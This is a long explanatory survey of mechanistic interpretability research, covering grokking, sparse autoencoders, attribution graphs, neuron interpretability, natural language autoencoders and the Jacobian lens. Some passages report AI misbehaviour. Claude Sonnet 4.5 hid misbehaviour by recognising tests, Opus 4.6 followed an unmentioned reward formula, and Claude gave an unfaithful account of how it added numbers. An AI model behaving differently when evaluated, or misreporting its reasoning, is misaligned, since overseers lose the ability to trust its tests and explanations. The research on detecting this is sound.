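The best-known success is a small network that does modular addition, the kind people do with hours. On a 12-hour clock, 5 hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because the count starts again at 12. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to do this with a modulus of 113 instead of 12. The network was a one-layer transformer, a small version of the type used for language.

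The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon answered those pairs correctly and nearly all the others wrongly, as if it had memorised a table. After much more training it became almost perfect on the other pairs too, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. Since it had not trained on those other pairs, it must have learned something more general than a table.

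The network first turns each number from 0 to 112 into a list of 128 numbers. Nanda and colleagues found that as the input goes from 0 to 112, the entries in this list rise and fall in waves of only a few frequencies. The coordinates of a point moving round a circle rise and fall in the same way, so the researchers guessed that the network treats each number as an angle and adds two numbers by adding their angles.

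A modulus of 7 makes this easy to follow. The number a gets the angle 2πka/7, where k is the frequency, meaning how many times the numbers go round the circle before they start again. With k = 1, each step is about 51.4 degrees, so 5 sits at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7. The network has the sine and cosine of each angle, not the angle itself, but it can combine them with a school formula:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

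For 5 and 4 this gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43), which is about −0.22. The matching formula for the sine gives 0.97. These are the coordinates of the point at 102.9 degrees, which is the position of the number 2. This is the correct answer, since 5 + 4 is 2 when the count starts again at 7.

The network then gives every possible answer c a score, cos(2πk(5 + 4 − c)/7), which is highest when c is the correct answer.

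| Possible answer c | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 2 | Score, k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to find the answer, but the wrong answers 1 and 3 score fairly close to it. With three frequencies, the scores of the wrong answers cancel out. Using several frequencies matters much more with a modulus of 113, where k = 1 alone would give the correct answer a score of 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

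The researchers checked the account in several ways. A weighted sum of cosines at those five frequencies accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. Most of the units in the middle layer computed a simple function at a single frequency. The network failed when the researchers erased the five frequencies, and did slightly better than before when they erased everything else. The mechanism formed gradually during training, well before the sudden improvement on new pairs, which came as the network lost its memorised answers.

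This is the most explicit statement of a learned skill so far. A reader can do the sum by the network's own method, which uses trigonometry that nobody had put into the network. But explaining this one task took a lot of work, even though mathematicians already understood it completely and the researchers already had the terms to describe the method, such as waves and angles.

### Two networks, two methods

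In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on the same addition and found that small changes in their design or starting weights could lead them to different algorithms. They called the method above the Clock and a second one the Pizza.

The Pizza method uses the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. For 5 and 4 with a modulus of 7, the midpoint lies in the direction of 231.4 degrees. Doubling this gives 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, again the position of 2. The method is weaker when the numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because the midpoint is then close to the centre and gives only a weak signal of direction. In effect, the network multiplies its score by the absolute value of cos(πk(a − b)/7), where a and b are the two numbers and k is the frequency. At k = 1 this factor is 0.90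 for 5 and 4, but only 0.22 for 1 and 4. At k = 2 it is 0.90 for 1 and 4, so a second frequency can compensate where the first is weak.

A Clock network and a Pizza network that are both always right have 100 per cent fidelity to each other, so no test of their answers could tell them apart. They can be distinguished by the strength of their scores and by their activations. Zhong and colleagues also found networks that ran several Pizzas in parallel, and some that used more complicated methods. McCracken and colleagues argued in 2025 that the Clock and the Pizza are both versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, so the number of algorithms depends partly on how detailed the description is.

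### Grading an explanation by the proof it allows

It is hard to say when such an explanation is good enough. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed using the explanation to prove that the network is right on at least a certain share of inputs. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof, a guaranteed share closer to the true one, or both.

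"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" uses knowledge of how small transformers work to prove how accurately they pick the largest number from a short list. With four numbers, each between 0 and 63, there are 64^4 possible lists, or about 16.8 million. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how it works. The network mostly works by giving far more attention to larger numbers and copying the one that gets the most attention. Someone who knows this can group the lists by their largest number, their last number and the largest of the rest, and check only the worst case in each group. There are at most 64^3 groups, or about 262,000. This proof is much shorter, but it guarantees a lower accuracy because it treats every list as if it were the worst in its group.

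Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing such proofs on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful understanding gave tighter guarantees. This makes proof-writing a demanding test of an explanation, because a vague label such as "this part handles big numbers" doesn't shorten a proof. The task also differs from Wurm's hard problem of checking arbitrary rules on arbitrary networks, because the proof can use structure already found in a particular network.

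The main obstacle was what they called structureless noise. A trained network differs from the tidy algorithm by many small errors with no pattern. A short proof cannot check each one, so it must assume that they all push towards the wrong answer, and the guarantee soon becomes too weak to be useful. Yip and colleagues (2024) did apply the approach to modular addition, showing that the middle units of a Pizza-like network approximate an integral, with each unit supplying one thin strip of the area under a curve. Nobody has produced a guarantee of this kind for a large language model.

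### Finding features in a language model

With language models, researchers do not know in advance which patterns to look for, and for years the individual units seemed impossible to interpret. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has units by overlapping them. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, so it is a point on a page, and the network must represent three features. It can assign them directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, measuring along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ignoring negative values leaves the right answer. If the first two are present together, each with strength 1, the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both look half as strong as they are. The arrangement works well as long as few features are present at once.

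A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this overlap. It takes an activation x and produces a long list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, from which it must rebuild x. Training makes the following total small:

(squared difference between x and the rebuilt x) + λ × (sum of the strengths in f),

where λ sets how strongly the training discourages using many features at once. Each feature also has a direction that the autoencoder learns, and the rebuilt x is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its strength. The blogger Sean Goedecke lists the practical steps. Researchers run a great deal of text through the language model and record the activations at one layer. They train the autoencoder on the recordings, and then a person or another language model reads the texts that go with each feature and gives it a label.

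Anthropic used this method on a small one-layer model in 2023, and in 2024 extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers increased its activation, the model kept bringing the bridge into its answers, which is good evidence that the feature influenced the output. But a feature's label only describes what the feature responds to, and working out the algorithm also requires knowing how features are connected.

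### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In 2025, Anthropic introduced attribution graphs to try to trace those connections for a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues set out the method in *Circuit Tracing*, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

The researchers first trained a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict the output of the model's middle layers from their input. Its 30 million features could then stand in for the model's own units. For each prompt, they recorded which features were active and added a correction for the transcoder's errors. They also held fixed the model's attention, the part that moves information from one word to another. With these things fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is its strength multiplied by a connecting weight. They drew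 these effects as arrows in a graph whose points are features. They then removed the weak arrows, grouped similar features by hand, and tested the resulting explanation by changing features in the original model.

In one example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, Dallas led to a group of Texas features, which led to Austin. When they swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered Sacramento. So the model had identified the state as an intermediate step without writing it down.

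For 36 + 59, the graph contained two main paths. One estimated the sum, using features that respond to numbers near 36 and near 59. The other found only the last digit, using a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which gives a number ending in 5. If the first path narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, for example, and the second gives a last digit of 5, only 95 fits. Neither path carried a 1 from one column to the next.

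When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, as children learn to do at school. This explanation is wrong about the carrying, though partly right about the last digits. Lindsey and colleagues suggested that the model had learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people write, and had learned to do arithmetic separately. The case closely resembles that of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, whose plausible reasons for choosing a pair of stockings had little to do with their choice, except that here researchers could look at some of the computation.

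The last-digit path is modular addition with a modulus of 10. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active in other text, including journal references, where the year can be worked out by adding the volume number to the journal's starting year. This makes it more likely that the feature is part of a general skill. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three other language models represent numbers partly as positions on circles and add them with something like the Clock method. Haiku's "feature for 6 plus 9" looks more like an entry in a table. The models may add in different ways, or the two accounts may describe the same kind of mechanism at different levels of detail.

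Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes. Even those graphs capture only part of the computation. They leave out how the model determines which words to attend to, because the method holds attention fixed, and the corrections for the transcoder's mistakes appear as points that nobody can interpret. Without the corrections, the transcoder version in the methods paper predicted the same next word as the original model only about half the time. Understanding one graph could take hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. Each graph explains only one prompt, so the 36 + 59 graph does not establish how the model adds in general.

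### Sparse autoencoders under test

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still hoped for something like an MRI scan that would fully reveal how a model works. That December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained why it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer models completely. Much of its disappointment was with sparse autoencoders, which it had studied for much of 2024.

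Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind had mostly measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt activations from a few features, which didn't show whether the autoencoders were useful. They then tested autoencoders on detecting requests meant to cause harm, including disguised ones. They expected a detector based on a few readable features to do well on unfamiliar examples, because it would be less likely to learn patterns that held only in the training data. To make the task harder, they included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a harmful text, and held back some types of disguise for the final test.

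The competing method was a linear probe, which learns one weight for each number in the activation and adds up the weighted numbers. The probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of examples. A detector that used one autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features fitted them but did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar kinds. Further training of the autoencoder on conversations closed about half of that gap. Probes did worse on activations that the autoencoder had rebuilt than on the originals, so the autoencoder had probably discarded relevant information. The features did help the researchers notice a flaw in their data, where formatting details such as closing brackets distinguished the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

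Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, that detectors built from autoencoder features did not consistently beat simple ones, and that simple methods could find flaws in data about as well as autoencoders. The two studies are not fully independent, because two of the DeepMind researchers worked on both.

A third test checked whether autoencoders find the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, describes tests on artificial data built from known features. Three of the four leading types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, while accounting for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. This is a purer version of the problem with the Clock and the Pizza, because the autoencoder can reproduce much of the activation and still describe it in the wrong terms.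 The data were artificial, so the percentages may not carry over to language models.

### Giving up on the whole

Google DeepMind's team still thought autoencoders were useful for finding things that nobody had thought to look for, such as a feature that responds to people and places the model has learned facts about. But larger autoencoders kept finding concepts that smaller ones had missed, with no sign that the remaining error would disappear. Networks also compensate when researchers remove a part, an effect called self-repair, which makes it hard to tell what the part was doing. Modern models act over many steps and write long chains of reasoning, so explaining the choice of a single word covers very little of what they do.

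The team suspected that a network has some clear structure that drives its main behaviour, along with many messy rules of thumb that also affect how well it performs. If so, the successes came from the clear structure, and the team was willing to work with that and leave the rest unexplained. Its favourite example was Anthropic's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model seemed to have stopped misbehaving but had in fact become better at noticing tests. When researchers subtracted from its activations a pattern associated with being tested, the rate of misbehaviour rose from zero to about 8 per cent. They had found the pattern by comparing a single pair of prompts, and autoencoder features worked no better. The result was useful even though their understanding of the model was very incomplete. The team admitted that the pattern might itself have contained something that encouraged misbehaviour,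 though it doubted this.

The change is reasonable for people who want safety results within about ten years, and the team said that this timeline was one of its assumptions. The change is weaker evidence about whether a full explanation is possible. The team said it could not rule out that more ambitious work would succeed with enough time, and some members wanted to keep more of that work. One reader replied that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their discoveries would be useful for.

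*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published in the same month, defended the original goal, arguing that knowing a mechanism makes it much easier to establish what is really going on. It cited progress in finding simpler and more faithful circuits, including OpenAI's work on language models trained with nearly all of their weights at zero. These models had so few connections that researchers could follow the whole circuit for a narrow task, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark in Python code. DeepMind objected to networks that are readable by design because it saw no sign that anyone could afford to train the largest models that way.

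Very small networks can be hard to explain too. *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of trained models with fewer than 1,500 weights that had not yet been explained.

### Were the neurons readable all along?

In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that much of the field had taken an unnecessary detour. He re-examined the evidence that had persuaded researchers, himself included, to give up on individual neurons, a network's middle units. A famous neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports his explanation that the neuron detected a V shape found in both.

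He also re-examined a circuit that he and Chris Olah had found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. This had become the standard picture of superposition, but he now reports that nothing later in the network recovers the car feature from those neurons. When he retrained the image model with ordinary design improvements but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. He thinks neurons usually develop by extending one function to related cases. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final list of texts it responded to might have called it an arbitrary mixture.

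Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. He calls his essay a working hypothesis and warns that the numbers depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be before researchers ignore it.

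*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, reports stricter tests on a more recent Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations for each input raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. That is a fairly easy test, since almost any description of a Colorado neuron would separate passages about Colorado from random ones. In a harder test, using a description to simulate a neuron's strong activations repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. In another, the agents wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion word pieces. Tigges and colleagues accept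 that some neurons do have several unrelated jobs.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by asking what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. In one example, a neuron responds to questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled. In *Part 2* they found neurons better than keyword search at detecting harmful text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Autoencoder features have the same weakness in that test, but unlike neurons they need extra training.

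Others were less impressed. According to Newsroom America, Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch and said that it did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings. In a reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised the work but pointed out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether it applies to their unpublished designs. testingthewaters also noted that one purpose of this research was to anticipate harmful behaviour in new situations, where descriptions that fit ordinary text may not help much.

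Cammarata and Hilton may both be right, because they are counting different things. Someone can know what each word in a long program means without knowing what the program does. The modular addition network had readable parts, but explaining it still required working out how they combined. Cammarata's evidence does change the starting point, because if most neurons have a describable job, researchers can study the network itself and avoid the errors that an autoencoder introduces. The messy tail that worried DeepMind may also be smaller than it looked, although a 2.9 per cent rise in loss could still include rare behaviour that matters a great deal.

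Anthropic moved in the same direction as DeepMind. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically aimed to understand the mechanisms fully, but over the past year had shifted substantially towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. His main reason was urgency. He wrote that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their outputs may catch fewer problems, and that recent misbehaviour by AI systems had created a need to investigate what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

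## Translating a network's internal states into words

Even when individual neurons have labels, someone still has to work out what a few thousand neurons active at the same moment mean together. In 2026 Anthropic published two methods that turn a whole activation into words. One trains a language model to describe the activation. The other calculates which words the activation makes the network more likely to output.

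### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the first method in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related method. Like a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed version is a passage of English.

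It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer receives the activation h in place of one word in a fixed prompt, and writes a description z of four or five short snippets. The reconstructor reads only z and produces a list of numbers R(z) that should be as close as possible to h. Training tries to make this quantity small:

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²,

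where ‖h − R(z)‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. The reconstructor can learn from slopes in the usual way. The verbalizer can't, because choosing one word over another is all or nothing. The training program therefore scores the verbalizer's descriptions by how well the reconstructor does with them, and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

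fraction = 1 − loss / (loss from always guessing the average activation).

If always guessing the average gave a loss of 10 and the reconstructor's loss was 3, the fraction would be 0.7. Perfect reconstruction scores 1.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore began with a warm start, in which they gave Claude Opus 4.5 many pieces of text, asked it to list what a language model must be "thinking about" where each one broke off, and trained both parts on the lists. This brought the fraction to about 0.3–0.4, and the main training raised it to 0.6–0.8. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs drifted into garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving. The loss itself doesn't require readable English, so the readability comes from the warm start and from a penalty for straying from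 its style.

### A mouse, an odd number and a Russian reply

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions capture anything the model uses. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who sees a carrot and has to grab it. The model normally ends the second line with "rabbit". The verbalizer's text for the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit several times, as if the model had planned the rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in that text. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. The edit worked about half the time, producing lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Some other lines made little sense.

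The edit may only have pushed the model towards the word "mouse", a problem that a second experiment avoids. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text and applied the resulting difference to the model, it gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit did not mention odd numbers. This is better evidence that the verbalizer's text described something that affected the model's choice. But the behaviour depended on small details of the setup, and it did not seem to recur on Anthropic's public service.

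The method has been most convincing as a source of ideas that people can check in other ways. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a prompt written entirely in English. One such prompt mentioned vodka, but the verbalizer's texts referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced vodka with champagne. They saw the same early signs in conversations where the model switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, so they suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. Anthropic also uses the method when auditing models before release.

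### Why a false text can score well

The verbalizer often confabulates. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside test of the method, found that for the Opus 4.6 version, 64 per cent of claims about a passage's theme held up, compared with 28 per cent of claims about named people or things and 24 per cent of claims about details. These figures cover only claims about the passage, which readers can check against the passage itself. There is no similar record for checking a claim about the model, such as that it suspects a trap. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the verbalizer's texts for themes and trusting a claim more if it recurs at several neighbouring words.

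The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. The loss gives little reason to expect a decline. Suppose a verbalizer for the digit reader wrote "Tuesday" whenever the image had an upper loop, and the reconstructor learned that "Tuesday" meant an upper loop. The reconstruction could then be perfect even though the description was false every time.

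A false description can also score well without any code. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, imagine a text that says a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list of words to identify the state, so replacing the claim about bad news with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class might barely change the score. They accept that the mouse and reward experiments show that the words picked out a state that mattered, but argue that reconstruction cannot show whether that state was a plan or a belief. They also criticise Anthropic for announcing the method as a way of turning Claude's thoughts into text, because a regulator might take such a text for testimony.

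The reconstructor also has the advantage of starting as a copy of the network's own layers. If it reads a text about the same subject as the original passage, it will produce much of the right activation through its own processing. A fraction of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that the words state 70 per cent of what the activation contained.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how much the truth of the descriptions matters, using the open model Qwen2.5-7B. In one run, Claude supplied deliberately false descriptions for the warm start. After full training, this autoencoder explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for one that started from honest descriptions. However, 99.3 per cent of the first autoencoder's claims were false or implausible. The honest version was not much better, with only 7.6 per cent of its claims plausible by the end, down from 21 per cent after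 the warm start. In another run, every description in the warm start ended with a call for the destruction of Carthage. Training did very little to remove false claims, but it removed this sentence within 100 steps, presumably because a sentence that never changes cannot help distinguish one activation from another. These models were much smaller than Opus 4.6, and their claims were far less accurate.

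Part of the explanation is that nearly all the texts quote the last word of the passage correctly, even when the rest is wrong. An autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about that last word reached 0.67. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced each of 1,517 specific claims in another Qwen autoencoder's texts with a false alternative, and the reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2 per cent of them. That is a lower bound, because the test often misses information that the activation is known to contain. Paraphrasing the text did little harm, but hiding its content words ruined the reconstruction, so the reconstruction seems to depend mostly on the general gist.

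Dingeto also found codes like the imaginary "Tuesday". In artificial data where the true content of every activation was known, all five ordinary training runs produced false wording that the reconstructor relied on. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that had never seen the pair's texts, most of this reliance disappeared, while true claims still helped. The large Claude autoencoders show little sign of such codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the autoencoders' texts or translating them into French only slightly reduced the variance explained.

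False details may still carry information. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an autoencoder that tends to write "James is alive" when the passage contains "Mike is alive". About 90 per cent of its specific details were false, yet the reconstructor depended heavily on the names. This may fit with Dingeto's result if the reconstructor relies on there being a man's name at that point but not on which name it is.

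Chalnev drew a similar lesson from the earliest version. Its descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but simple linear probes classified the same activations better. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev took the high score mostly as confirmation that the round trip from activation to text and back worked, not that the descriptions were good.

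### Can anyone use the texts to predict the model?

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find its cause. In one case, the open model Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 out of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it misread the code in 1 out of 30. The original names had suggested a range that the arithmetic did not produce.

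The researchers then showed a second AI model a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better when it could also read natural language autoencoder texts about the first model's activations, or when it was given sparse autoencoder features. The texts usually mentioned both the thing that the edit would change and the behaviour. But among the edits that did change the behaviour, the texts stated that one caused the other only 0.6 per cent of the time. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that such texts explain what a model does, although the same tools have helped find planted behaviour in audits.

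The texts that a natural language autoencoder writes about a model's activations can contain information that the model cannot give when asked. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked the small model Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of an old book and the native language of someone writing in English. For nearly every phrasing of the question, Qwen answered better from autoencoder texts about its own activations than from the document. Its activations therefore held clues that it failed to use when answering from the document. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the documents alone, which suggests that Qwen's difficulty was partly that it was bad at answering the question.

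Bazzani and Mossing also tried to improve the texts by rewarding claims that a checker could confirm and penalising ones it could refute. Doing this for the last 50 training steps made the texts substantially more accurate, but doing it throughout training made them vague and hedged. Longer training also did not always help. Early in training, the texts got better at dating books and at naming the technique behind a mathematical answer, but they then got worse at both while reconstruction kept improving.

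### The words a state disposes a model to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduced the second method, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It calculates how a slight change in an activation would affect the model's later words. It involves no separate writer that could make things up.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. On average over many texts, raising the first by 1 adds 2 to the score of "spider" and 1 to the score of "web", now or later in the text. Raising the second by 1 adds 2 to "web" and nothing to "spider". An activation of (3, 1) then gives "spider" a score of 6 and "web" a score of 5, so the lens lists "spider" first and "web" second.

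For a real model, the calculation starts with a table of average slopes for each layer:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t).

Here h(t) is the activation at word t in the chosen layer, and h_final(t′) is the activation in the last layer at the same word or a later one. The slopes are of the same kind as those used in training, but they measure the effect on the final activation instead of on the loss. The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. The lens then gives every word piece in the model's vocabulary a score:

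lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h)).

W is the table the model already uses to turn its final activation into scores for the next word, "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into shares that add up to 1.

Averaging separates the network's general tendency to produce a word from the effect of one particular text. An older method, the logit lens, omits J and applies W directly to the middle layers, as if they represented information the same way the last layer does. This works tolerably near the end of the network but much less well in earlier layers.

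The lens can show intermediate steps that a model never writes down. Given the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens ranks "spider" high in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction in the activations, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such questions, swapping the unwritten step produced the answer that matched the new step 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in Haiku 4.5. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens on Opus 4.5 gave 21, then 42, then 49 in later layers.

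In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, first author of the modular addition study, considered whether a model might reach an answer without the apparent middle step. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, it might combine a general "Frenchness" with "capital city" and reach Paris without ever identifying France. If so, swapping out France and swapping out Paris should work at about the same depth in the network. In Anthropic's tests, swapping out the middle step took effect distinctly earlier than swapping out the answer. Nanda found this persuasive, although the two swaps worked about equally well in some of the prompts he examined on an open Qwen model.

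### Writing Spanish without using the word "Spanish"

A combination of a few word directions can account for only a small part of an activation, which Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space. About 25 directions are typically active at once, and together they never account for more than 10 per cent of the variance.

The part of a concept's internal pattern that lies in the J-space accounts for only about 6 or 7 per cent of the pattern's variance, but it matters a great deal for what the model can report. The researchers separated this part from the rest of the pattern. They then asked the model to think of, say, a sport and name it, and tried to swap in a different one. Swapping the J-space part put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest.

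The researchers then gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped its word directions for "Spanish" and "French". Asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French. Asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour". But it could still continue the passage in fluent Spanish and tell when someone had inserted a French sentence. Results were much the same across eight passages. The model evidently writes Spanish using other representations, which do not depend on the one it uses to name the language. The neuroscientists Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) were struck by the resemblance to unconscious processing in people, as they write in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

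With Spanish, the language's name was in the J-space during every task, even when the model did not need it. Character counts behaved differently. To continue a text with fixed-width lines, a model has to track line length so that it knows where to break. No numbers appeared in the lens while Sonnet 4.5 did this. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. After they swapped counts in the forties for counts in the sixties, it answered 65. The swap also changed its answer from F to S when it was asked only for the number's first letter, but it did not affect where the model broke the lines. So the model can use routine information without putting it into a reportable form, and can put it into that form when a question calls for it.

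Gurnee and colleagues also erased the ten most active word directions in the J-space at each word, over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Even the heaviest erasure barely affected the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions, judge whether a review was positive, or find an answer in a given text. Accuracy on questions with an unspoken middle step fell almost to zero. Performance on summarizing, translating and writing sonnets fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once, probably because it could keep the intermediate results in its written text.

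Some of what a network does depends on a form that the network can put into words, but most of its internal activity does not take that form. Which tasks depend on it is not simply a matter of difficulty, since translation needs the J-space and answering multiple-choice exam questions mostly does not. A share of 10 per cent of the variance also does not mean 10 per cent of the skill, because variance measures how much the network's internal values vary, and a small change in them may decide the answer.

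### What the lens misses

Some of the remaining 90 per cent may be describable, because the lens has a very restricted vocabulary in which each direction stands for a single word piece. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that if "photo" appears, nobody can tell from that alone whether the model represents photographs or photoperiodism, the response of plants to day length. Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and to list others that are not there. For example, many models split numbers into separate digits, so the lens has no entry for twenty-two, although the models probably have a direction for it.

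The J-lens also gives little readable output in roughly the first third of the layers. Those layers may contain nothing the model is ready to put into words, or the lens may miss what is there. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a test on a small model from 2019, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens. The test used at most 150 texts to calculate J, so it is weak evidence against results on much larger models.

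Mathematical work has begun to explain what the Jacobian lens picks out. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, treat it as a linear approximation to the model's expected output and find that it mainly captures a few concepts over a short stretch of text. Ostrow (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, shows that it favours directions whose effects stay coherent as they pass through the network. The lens could therefore miss information that influences the model but has more scattered effects.

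In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) noted in *Circuits Updates* that some positions in the texts give very noisy slopes, which spoil the average. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, calculates a separate table of slopes for each group, and combines the tables with learned weights that mostly discard the bad groups. The result is still one table per layer, and in their tests it found the unspoken steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

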